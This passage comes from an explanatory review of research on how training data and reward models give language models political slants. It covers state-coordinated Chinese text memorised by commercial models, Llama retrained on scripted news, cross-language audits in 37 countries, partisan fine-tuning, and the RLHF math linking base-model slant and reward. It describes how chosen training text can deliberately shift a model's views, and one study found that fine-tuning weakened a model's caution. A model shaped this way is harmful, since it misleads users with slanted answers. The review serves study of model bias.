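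About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Several of the search terms behind the highest of these figures are official vocabulary. To count as mentioning a Central Committee plenum, a document had to contain the Chinese for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". Someone complaining about the government on a forum would rarely write all three. The highest rates therefore describe documents written in formal political language, and the share for everyday political talk in Chinese may be much lower.

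Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches include the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*, but also a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The top site, which belongs to the Party's Beijing committee, supplied only 4,059 of the 3.1 million matches. A developer who blocked every state news outlet would still collect most of this text. The presence of so much of it on other sites also helps explain why Li and colleagues, who searched a different corpus by web address, attributed only 0.2% of its Chinese pages to state media.

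Most of the matched documents share some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that combines several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the more common route is the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet, which can happen without anyone ordering it. News outlets also quote one another. Schlessinger and colleagues (2025) traced this in Russia in *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference*. They estimate that state-controlled media caused 24.7% of the cases in which the radio station Echo of Moscow used a quotation after those media had used it.

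The study therefore measures official wording, whoever wrote the page. That category is broader than state media, and whether the difference matters depends on how the text influences a model. If a model learns from repeated phrases, it may learn as much from a slogan on a machine manufacturer's website as from the same slogan in the *People's Daily*.

The paper also finds 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the researchers identified the matches by their wording and the Wikipedia documents by their web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which makes the state-coordinated share about 12 times as large. The 12-fold figure is the better one to quote, and it is still a big difference for two collections of similar size.

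### Phrases that commercial models complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, and the researchers note in an article for Good Authority that AI companies could have spotted state-coordinated text and excluded it. Study 2 therefore looks for traces of that text in the models themselves. Language models memorise a small part of their training data, especially passages that recur often, and larger models memorise more. If a model can finish a distinctive sentence from its opening words, that sentence was probably in its training data.

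The researchers used a statistical method to pick 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and 993 phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. A continuation counted as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn it into the original was less than 40% of the length of the longer text. Five models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases.

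A model perfectly completed a state phrase that lists Xi Jinping Thought, the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". The ordinary web phrases include legal boilerplate, such as a notice that an article represents only its author's views. Both kinds of phrase are formulaic, so a model might complete either one simply because the language allows few other endings.

To test this, Waight and colleagues counted how many different ways each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million documents. Only one continuation appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6.47% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models completed them at least as often, so repetition in the training text is a likelier explanation than predictable wording.

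But a model could have learned a short slogan like the Two Upholds from scholars or foreign newspapers, who also quote it. The researchers therefore ran a harder test on whole passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. Across the five models, they found 50 successful completions, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50 completions and Claude 3 Sonnet produced one.

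The models succeeded 50 times in about 32,500 attempts, a rate of roughly 0.15%, and the researchers treat this only as proof that such text is in the training data. Some of the fifty are weaker evidence than others. Several are telegrams of condolence from Xi, including one to Vladimir Putin after a plane fire in Moscow and one to Lebanon's president after the Beirut explosion. These two end in nearly the same words, so a model that knew the formula could have completed either without having seen it. However, three models completed a report of a 2015 interest rate cut with both new rates, 5.1% and 2.25%. They could not have worked out those numbers from a formula, though they could have learned them from another report of the same decision.

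Study 2 makes it very likely that the commercial models were trained on text with this wording, but it can't show how much of that text there was. A model that has memorised a sentence also won't necessarily agree with it in its answers, since it may be able to recite the Party's slogans and still call China a dictatorship.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether the text changes a model's opinions, one would ideally train two large models from scratch, with and without it, and compare them. This would be far too expensive. In study 3, Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They made three versions:

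- one trained on scripted news
- one trained on unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- one trained on general Chinese web text from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated articles

The scripted version would prove little on its own. If it praised the Chinese government more than the original Llama did, the cause could be the scripts, news about China in general, or simply more training on Chinese text. The version trained on web text shows the effect of Chinese text without official wording. The version trained on unscripted news adds the subjects and style of a controlled press, so the remaining gap between the two news versions should mostly reflect the scripting.

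The researchers saved a checkpoint every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They fine-tuned each checkpoint and the original Llama 2 on the same 6,706 example instructions, nearly all in English, so that the models could answer questions. Then they asked every checkpoint 144 questions in Chinese about China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If GPT-4o picked the checkpoint's answer 50% of the time, that would mean no change.

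After 6,400 scripted articles, the answer was more favourable in almost 80% of the comparisons. All three kinds of text pushed the model in this direction, but scripted news had the strongest effect. To see how far the answers moved, one has to read them. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the models gave these answers in Chinese, here summarised in English:

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| none | yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
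| 64,000 general web documents | yes, a state led by the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | no, a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | no, a democratic country whose socialist system is a form of democracy |

The answers to this question fit a neat pattern, but that isn't true of every question, so a single one is a poor guide to the averages over all 144. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the original model said that they were, "to a certain extent". The versions trained on scripted news and on web text agreed without reservation, and the web-text version added the false claim that China has a multi-party system. Only the version trained on unscripted news objected that candidates need government approval.

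Improved fluency in Chinese is unlikely to be the main cause of the main result. Llama 2 had seen so little Chinese text that training on any more of it would have made the model more fluent, and a judge might mistake fluency for a favorable attitude. But greater fluency should have improved answers about other countries as much as answers about China, and they changed much less. The main result also held when GPT-4o rated each answer by itself instead of comparing two, and when the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

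Scripted news also changed the model's answers about China in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the articles' simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. English answers also changed, but less. This pattern makes sense if the model ties what it learns partly to particular tokens, and it is why the researchers then compared languages in commercial models.

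The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training. Models tend to retain the most from the last text they are trained on, and Llama was trained on the scripted articles at the end, with little other text mixed in. In a commercial model's training data, the articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers call the result a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

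Post-training may weaken the effect further. The shift towards Beijing became smaller when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, even though there were only a few thousand general-purpose examples. Commercial developers fine-tune far more heavily. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues on planted comments, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the comments' effect.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

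Outside researchers cannot retrain GPT-4o without Chinese news, so Study 4 compares commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. If answers in Chinese draw more on Chinese text, they should be more favorable to the Chinese government than answers in English. The questions include whether Xi Jinping is a good leader and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp".

In this study, human judges preferred GPT-3.5's Chinese-prompted answers 75.3% of the time. The researchers had registered the design in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the most favorable analysis. For questions not about China, the average was 52.8%, but results for individual questions tended towards the extremes, with the judges mostly preferring the Chinese-prompted answer for some and the English-prompted one for others.

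Waight and colleagues then ran 828 questions about six countries through four models, with GPT-4o judging the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judging the Claude models. This is how often the judge found the Chinese-prompted answer about China more favourable:

| Developer | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 88.2% |

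The gap between languages was wider in the more capable models. This may be because larger models memorise more, but the models also differ in training data and post-training.

Answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable when the prompt was in Chinese. The Chinese-prompted answer was the more favourable one in 53.5% to 77.8% of cases, depending on the model. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. These results are equally consistent with models absorbing the Chinese state's view of its allies and rivals or the views of ordinary people writing in Chinese.

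For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and to GPT-4o. DeepSeek gave the answer more favourable to China on 99% of the questions in both languages. The gap between the two models was even more consistent than the gap between languages within one model. Training text may explain only part of this gap, because the rules that Pan and Xu describe also require Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to restrict politically sensitive content.

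Researchers' questions can be blunter than the ones people normally ask a chatbot, so study 5 uses questions from real users. Most come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The researchers took 822 Chinese-language requests from it that mention Xi or the Communist Party, and added 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. They translated the requests into English and compared the answers as before. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese.

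They also sorted a sample of the political requests in WildChat by purpose. Half were for a piece of writing, typically a school essay or a text for work. Another 30% sought information or opinions, and 18.4% were for proofreading, translation or summaries. A pupil who needs an essay on the Party for a Chinese school presumably wants a positive one, and a model may infer this from the language of the request. Part of the difference could therefore come from the model adapting to its likely audience, and not simply from a greater number of favourable Chinese documents, although the result for the user is much the same.

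### Thirty-seven other countries

If media control affects chatbot answers by shaping the training text, the same pattern should appear outside China. For study 6, Waight and colleagues looked for countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, because the national press would then supply much of a model's training text in that language. They required that at least 70% of the language's speakers live in the country, that it be an official national language, and that commercial models write it reasonably well. This left 37 countries, from Turkmenistan and Vietnam to Denmark and Japan. China, Russia and North Korea are not among them, so the study tests the pattern on new cases.

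The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country on its leaders, institutions and political system, in both the national language and English. They compared the share of answers that were more favourable in the national language with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language. For the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be harsher in the national language. The researchers suggest that a competitive press produces more negative news about its own government.

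This pattern rules out two simple explanations. Models are not just favouring whichever country's language the user writes in, because Danish answers do not favour Denmark as Turkmen answers favour Turkmenistan. Nor are models just giving vaguer, and so less critical, answers in languages they handle less well. That would also make answers about other countries less critical in those languages, but the trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China.

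English is also an imperfect baseline, because most English text about Turkmenistan is written by foreigners, many of them critical. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese gave similar results, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. This makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to English, but they could still reflect foreign authorship, because Spanish text about Turkmenistan is also written by foreigners.

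With 37 countries, a correlation can't separate the effect of press freedom from that of other factors that tend to accompany it. Countries with a freer press are on average richer and more democratic, and their languages may receive more attention from AI companies. A more direct test would use the audit by Li and colleagues to compare the models' answers with the amount of state media in each language's training text. In their corpus, state media make up at least 5% of all pages in Serbian and Kazakh, and controlled outlets supply nearly all of those state media pages in Serbian and about two thirds in Kazakh. Norwegian Nynorsk has a comparable share of state media, but from independent broadcasters. If text from controlled outlets is the cause, answers in Serbian and Kazakh should be more favorable to the government than answers in Nynorsk.

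The original audits are already old, as they used answers from between late 2023 and early 2025. Waight and colleagues have since repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with current models and published the results on a companion site. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89 across 38 countries, which is very strong for data of this kind. Every model they tested was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, and some of its English answers used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". These results show that the pattern has persisted across several generations of models, but the repeated studies use the same design and so leave the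 same questions about the cause.

### Explanations that remain

The most obvious rival explanation is that many people in China think well of their government, and models trained on what they write pick up their views without the Publicity Department's involvement. The training experiment partly supports this, since even web text without official wording made Llama more favourable to China. But scripted news had a stronger effect than unscripted news on similar subjects, so ordinary opinion can't be the whole explanation, at least for Llama.

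Ordinary opinion is also hard to separate from media control. People who read a controlled press may come to share its views. Those who disagree may keep quiet, and censors delete some of what they do write. All of this shapes any corpus of "ordinary" Chinese text, and Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of the state's influence.

The studies offer evidence for two claims. The narrower one is that scripted articles and their wording make commercial models favour Beijing. The evidence for this is indirect: the wording is in an open corpus, commercial models have memorised some of it, and similar articles changed two small models. The broader claim is that a government's control over what people can publish affects how models write about that government. The comparison of 37 countries supports only the broader claim, because it measures press freedom and not scripted news. The broader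 claim has stronger support because it doesn't depend on tracing particular documents into a secret training set, but it is harder to act on because filtering training data can't supply text that people were afraid to write.

Post-training that differs by language is harder to rule out as an explanation. If companies train their models to be even-handed mainly in English, a gap between English and Chinese could arise without any difference in the pretraining text. Post-training could also explain the trend across countries if companies do more of it in Danish than in Turkmen and it mainly affects answers about contested governments. The effect of Chinese fine-tuning examples on Llama shows that the language of post-training can matter. None of the six studies compares a commercial model before and after post-training, since the companies don't release the earlier versions. Bladon and Bent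 also found that most open base models are nearly neutral between states, which is some evidence against an explanation based on pretraining, although they used a very different test.

Using a model as the judge adds another uncertainty. GPT-4o judged which answers were favourable in the Llama experiment and in much of the rest, and its own answers about China depend on the language. If its standards also vary by language, it might misjudge the comparison. Waight and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the judge each pair of answers in both languages and averaging the results. For the audit in Chinese and English, they also used labels from three research assistants on a sample to correct the estimates, which barely changed. The human judges in study 4 independently found the same pattern. The comparison of 37 countries was checked less thoroughly, because the checks that the researchers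 list for it replace one judging model with another and don't include human readers of Georgian or Uzbek.

Published criticism has so far focused more on the choice of target than on the methods. The blog flyingpenguin objects that the paper's criteria for Chinese state media apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources, such as the official story of George Washington. This is a fair point about the baseline, since English answers also reflect institutions that shape what people write. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, which Waight and colleagues expect to work for companies, interest groups and religious denominations as well. They tested it on public health advice, using 41 different vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, and report that institutions other than state media can also influence models, especially where a language is spoken mostly in one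 country.

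## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

Waight and colleagues made two small models more favourable to Beijing by training them further on Chinese scripted news. Other researchers have run the same kind of experiment on left-right politics. These experiments are the most direct test of whether training text can cause a slant, because only the text changes. But the researchers choose the text, and it is often far more one-sided than what a developer would collect. A positive result therefore shows that text can cause a slant, but not how much of a commercial chatbot's slant came from its training text.

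### Partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, studied RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are now only of historical interest. They collected six bodies of text of similar size, three from news sources (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three from Reddit forums (left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning). They removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, then continued each model's pretraining on each body of text. Finally, they gave the models the Political Compass test, an online quiz of 62 statements that scores people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

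Left-leaning text mostly moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) on the social scale. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa 1.60 points on the social scale and news moved it 0.64, while on the economic scale news moved it 0.90 and Reddit 0.61. Feng and colleagues also tried to push the model to a political extreme by adding more text and more passes through it, but the model stayed well short of either end.

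The researchers also turned the RoBERTa versions into hate speech detectors. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 out of 100, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.4. On hate speech against white people, the order reversed, with 86.2 for the left-leaning version and 86.9 for the right-leaning one. These gaps are small, but they show that a slant can affect a task in which nobody asks the model for an opinion.

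*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) applied the idea to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are more modern chatbots but also long out of date. It used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The right-wing material came from Truth Social posts, and the left-wing material came from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, selected the usable posts and wrote a matching request for each, producing 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. It also wrote opposing answers to the same requests, producing 2,800 and 2,300 preference pairs, respectively, for DPO.

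Both kinds of data moved the models in the intended direction. GPT-4 scored their answers from 0 (left) to 20 (right), and Llama 3's scores approached 20 after training on the right-leaning examples. The evaluation used only five prompts, one of which appears twice in the paper's list. Training on raw posts without matching requests worked less well. Even the successful versions could give odd answers. When asked about its ideology, a Mistral model trained on left-leaning examples said it was a libertarian who believed in the rule of law.

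### Small and ordinary datasets

Agiza and colleagues deliberately trained models to be partisan. More recent experiments use less data, and some of it contains no open partisanship. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. One version of the answers stressed free markets, one leaned left, and one was meant to be balanced. All three were written in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians, and all three passed OpenAI's screening.

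The models changed their answers on subjects that never came up in training, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, training on right-leaning economics moved answers in other areas an average of 0.19 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved them 0.17 to the left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The right-trained model also became more likely to pick "right" or "starboard" when asked about physical directions, which suggests that part of the effect is word association.

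Training on practical material had much the same effect. A set of 62 questions about pricing, forecasting and investment produced roughly three quarters of the shift, and 50 workplace answers in the style of a diversity-minded HR consultant produced 90% of the left-leaning version's shift. The economics answers that were meant to be balanced moved the model slightly to the right. A company could therefore give its chatbot a political slant unintentionally by training it on business or workplace questions.

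Three further results qualify this finding. Google's Gemma 3 shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of generic assistant data halved the left-leaning model's shift, and the right-leaning model then changed significantly in only two of ten areas. On 85 prompts inviting extreme left-wing answers, the *right*-trained GPT-4.1 also became more extreme, rising from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the change must therefore be a general reduction in the model's caution rather than a slant in either direction.

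Ordinary fine-tuning data can also set a model's stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found this in *Value Drifts* by saving checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during post-training. They compared two popular datasets that weren't designed to be political, the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat and the machine-written requests and answers in Alpaca. At each checkpoint, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

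After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by one point and the supportive share by 15. These changes match the datasets' own leanings, since 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the questions were neutral and 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Alpaca's examples are supportive across topics, so its agreeable tone may explain this better than any view on immigration.

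A slant learned in one language can carry over to others. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used DPO on 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos to train two small models to agree with one side and disagree with the other. They then tested the models on 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Although all the training was in English, the models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages.

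The training examples had the same agree-or-disagree format as the test, so the measured shift was probably larger than what users would notice. When Weeber and colleagues asked for short opinionated texts instead, nearly all the versions still leaned left, though the right-trained ones leaned left less strongly.

This result is some evidence against the idea that chatbots are less even-handed in Chinese because post-training in English doesn't carry over. But Weeber and colleagues did not test Chinese, and the five languages they tested share an alphabet and many tokens. Scripted Chinese news also changed Llama's English answers less than its Chinese ones, so transfer between languages is not always complete.

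### How preference training combines data and reward

All these experiments change the examples a model learns from. A developer who uses RLHF can also change the reward, and can work out fairly exactly how the examples and the reward combine.

First, annotators compare answers, and a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to predict their choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, describes the usual rule, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

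exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

So r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. If annotators prefer A 60% of the time, an accurate reward model will give A a score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. Only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same number to both doesn't change the predicted preference.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Without a restraint, it could drift into whatever strange text happens to get the highest score. The training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln[P_new(y) / P_base(y)] over the answers y that the new model gives. Here P_base is the starting model's probability of an answer and P_new the trained model's. The quantity to maximise is

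average reward − (1/β) × divergence

where β sets how much the reward counts. A larger β means a weaker restraint. (Many papers, including the one by Bhatia and colleagues, use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one.)

At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. For this to hold, r(y) − (1/β) ln[P_new(y) / P_base(y)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the result that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, take as their starting point:

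P_new(y) = P_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained probability is thus proportional to the starting probability times exp(β × reward). To compare two answers, divide the formula for A by the formula for B. Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × [r(A) − r(B)]

Suppose A argues for a higher minimum wage, B argues against it, and β is 5. The table shows four combinations of starting model and annotators.

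| Starting model picks A | Annotators prefer A | Log-odds before | Added by the reward | Log-odds after | Trained model picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 50% | 60% | 0 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 88% |
| 55% | 60% | 0.20 | 2.03 | 2.23 | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | −2.20 | 2.03 | −0.17 | 46% |

In the first row, even-handed annotators leave the slant from the training text unchanged, because preference training moves a model towards the middle only if the reward favours the middle. In the second, a modest majority of annotators who favour A turns a neutral model into one that takes A's side almost nine times in ten. The fourth model is nearly neutral because its starting point and its reward were slanted in opposite directions. Testing only the finished model would not reveal either slant.

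The result depends heavily on β. Agiza and colleagues used a DPO setting that corresponds to a β of 10, which would raise the 90% in the third row to 99%. The calculation also applies to DPO because DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF. However, real training stops before it reaches that optimum, and the reward model's scores are only estimates of what annotators prefer. The starting model has usually already been fine-tuned, so the "before" column combines the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

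Bhatia and colleagues tested what happens when the reward difference is small. They trained their fine-tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. They concluded that preference training changes stances little or not at all. But in their results, supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 percentage points with PPO, the classic reinforcement-learning method, and by 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

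They then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When they swapped the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, which it had rarely expressed before. The table's last row shows this pattern. PPO hardly changed the model in either direction, although it had more effect when the researchers weakened the penalty. The content of the pairs and the strength of the penalty matter at least as much as whether a developer uses preference training.

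### Reward models that lean left

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing reward models have a political slant. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on a single topic, such as police reform versus more power for the police. They then scored the statements with three open reward models trained on ordinary human preference data. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, though the models also differed in their training data.

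This made the reward a plausible source of political slant, but preference data mix many things, including helpfulness, politeness and accuracy. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models on truthfulness alone. They used three sizes of the base model Pythia and four datasets of true and false statements, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was again usually larger in the larger models.

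Explicitly political content in the truthfulness data can't account for much of the lean, because the researchers removed the political examples before training the models they report. They found these examples by searching for keywords and checking the results by hand. About 2% of the misconceptions dataset was political, and less than 1% of the others. The science questions included 35 on climate change, one of which attributed recent warming mainly to human actions.

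Style could also have produced this lean. If false statements contain "not" more often, and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model might score both lower because of that word. The researchers tested this with a simple model that only counts runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, so style may explain that dataset, but its results did not clearly match on the other three datasets. But a word counter can miss subtler differences in style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that superficial features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's, so reward models pick up such cues from their training data.

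The test statements are also a weak point, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides and may have made the left's case sound more like a statement of fact. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is a prediction of jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies distort the market and waste money. A reward model trained on plain facts could score the first higher because of its tone. The researchers used two other models to check that each statement was on the intended side, but not whether the two sides were equally well worded.

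On some topics, the left-leaning statement may be closer to the evidence. If that fully explained the lean, the lean should be strongest in disputes about facts. The ordinary reward models partly fit this pattern, with the largest gaps on climate change and animal rights. On taxes, they slightly preferred the right-leaning statements. But the truthfulness-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions and furthest right on the death penalty, and both disputes are largely about values.

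The remaining possible explanation is that the lean came from the starting model. All 12 truthfulness-trained models began as Pythia, whose training corpus, the Pile, leans left by document count. A preference from pretraining could survive brief training on school science. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since Ceron and colleagues found no significant match between Pythia's answers and the Pile. One could test it by training a reward model to prefer *false* statements. The lean should then reverse if it came from rewarding truth, and stay if it came from pretraining.

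### What a reward model inherits

Christian and colleagues provide much better evidence that reward models inherit preferences, though not political ones. They studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and others on Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

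The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the *worst* thing, as would be expected if it reflected a real preference. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. An earlier study by some of the same researchers included two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love".

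To find where the difference began, the researchers looked at the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words. The same split appeared in both the chat versions and the base models, which have had no preference training. The researchers also trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early and then stayed roughly constant for the last two thirds of training.

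The gap shrank as the researchers increased the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of it. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's preferences as well.

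Christian and colleagues measured general values, not views of parties or states. Ranking "freedom" above "love" doesn't place a model on the left or the right, and the study doesn't show whether Llama-based reward models prefer Republicans or Americans. It also relied mainly on one-word answers. The mechanism does carry over to political slant, though, and it complicates the formula above. If a reward model inherits preferences from the same kind of base model that it is used to train, the base model's slant enters the sum twice, once through the starting log-odds and again through the reward. Preference training could then strengthen an existing slant even if the annotators had none.

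### Whose preferences the reward reflects

People often attribute the left-leaning slant of chatbots to the annotators. Weeber and colleagues credit one version of this explanation to Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who suggested that the crowdworkers behind the training data tend to be young, well educated and liberal. According to the review *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the same study found that models trained with RLHF moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated Americans. That finding is consistent with the annotator explanation but also with several others, and companies rarely say who their annotators are.

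Elle measured the reward models directly and got a different answer. She had seven open reward models score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into distributions of answers, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was broadly similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, and those at the political extremes ranked low.

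This is hard to reconcile with the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found, especially as both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Much of the conflict probably comes from the methods. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements scores higher, while Elle converted scores into distributions of answers and compared those. Reward scores have no natural scale for this conversion. If a model's scores for the options are close together, the conversion spreads its answers almost evenly, and the model will best match whichever group's members disagree most with each other. A reward model could therefore resemble less educated Southerners on this measure without sharing their majority view on any question.

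Researchers can vary the annotators to measure their influence on a model instead of guessing at it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related subjects from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Everyone rated answers from the same pool, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate models on each group's ratings. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

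Who the annotators are can thus change a model, even when the amount of data and the method stay the same. But the researchers measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political positions. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so "liberal feedback" covered a wide range of preferences. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict.

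Annotators can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites decades of polling research in which the options offered strongly affected what people seemed to prefer. The answers annotators see usually come from language models, and Ali and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries, in which the models' preferences varied much less than the people's. If both answers to a question about immigration take the same cautious position, a conservative annotator and a liberal one may pick the same answer because it is clearer, and neither can teach the model anything about their views on immigration.

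Bhatia and colleagues note that developers often have models write the answers and another model, rather than a person, score them, as in UltraFeedback. The political views of crowdworkers then affect the trained model only indirectly, through whatever the scoring model learned from people earlier. For a model trained this way, one would want to know the scoring model's political slant and where it came from.

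## Comparing models before and after post-training

A chatbot's answers reflect both the slant of its base model and any slant added in post-training. To separate the two, Bladon and Bent put the same questions to seven base models and to the chat versions that the same companies made from them. They conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

Three of the models are Western: Llama 3 from Meta, Gemma 4 from Google and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI. Four are Chinese: Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Baichuan 2 from Baichuan, GLM 4 from Zhipu AI and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI. All have seven to nine billion weights, few enough to run on a single gaming graphics card.

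### Balancing the stories

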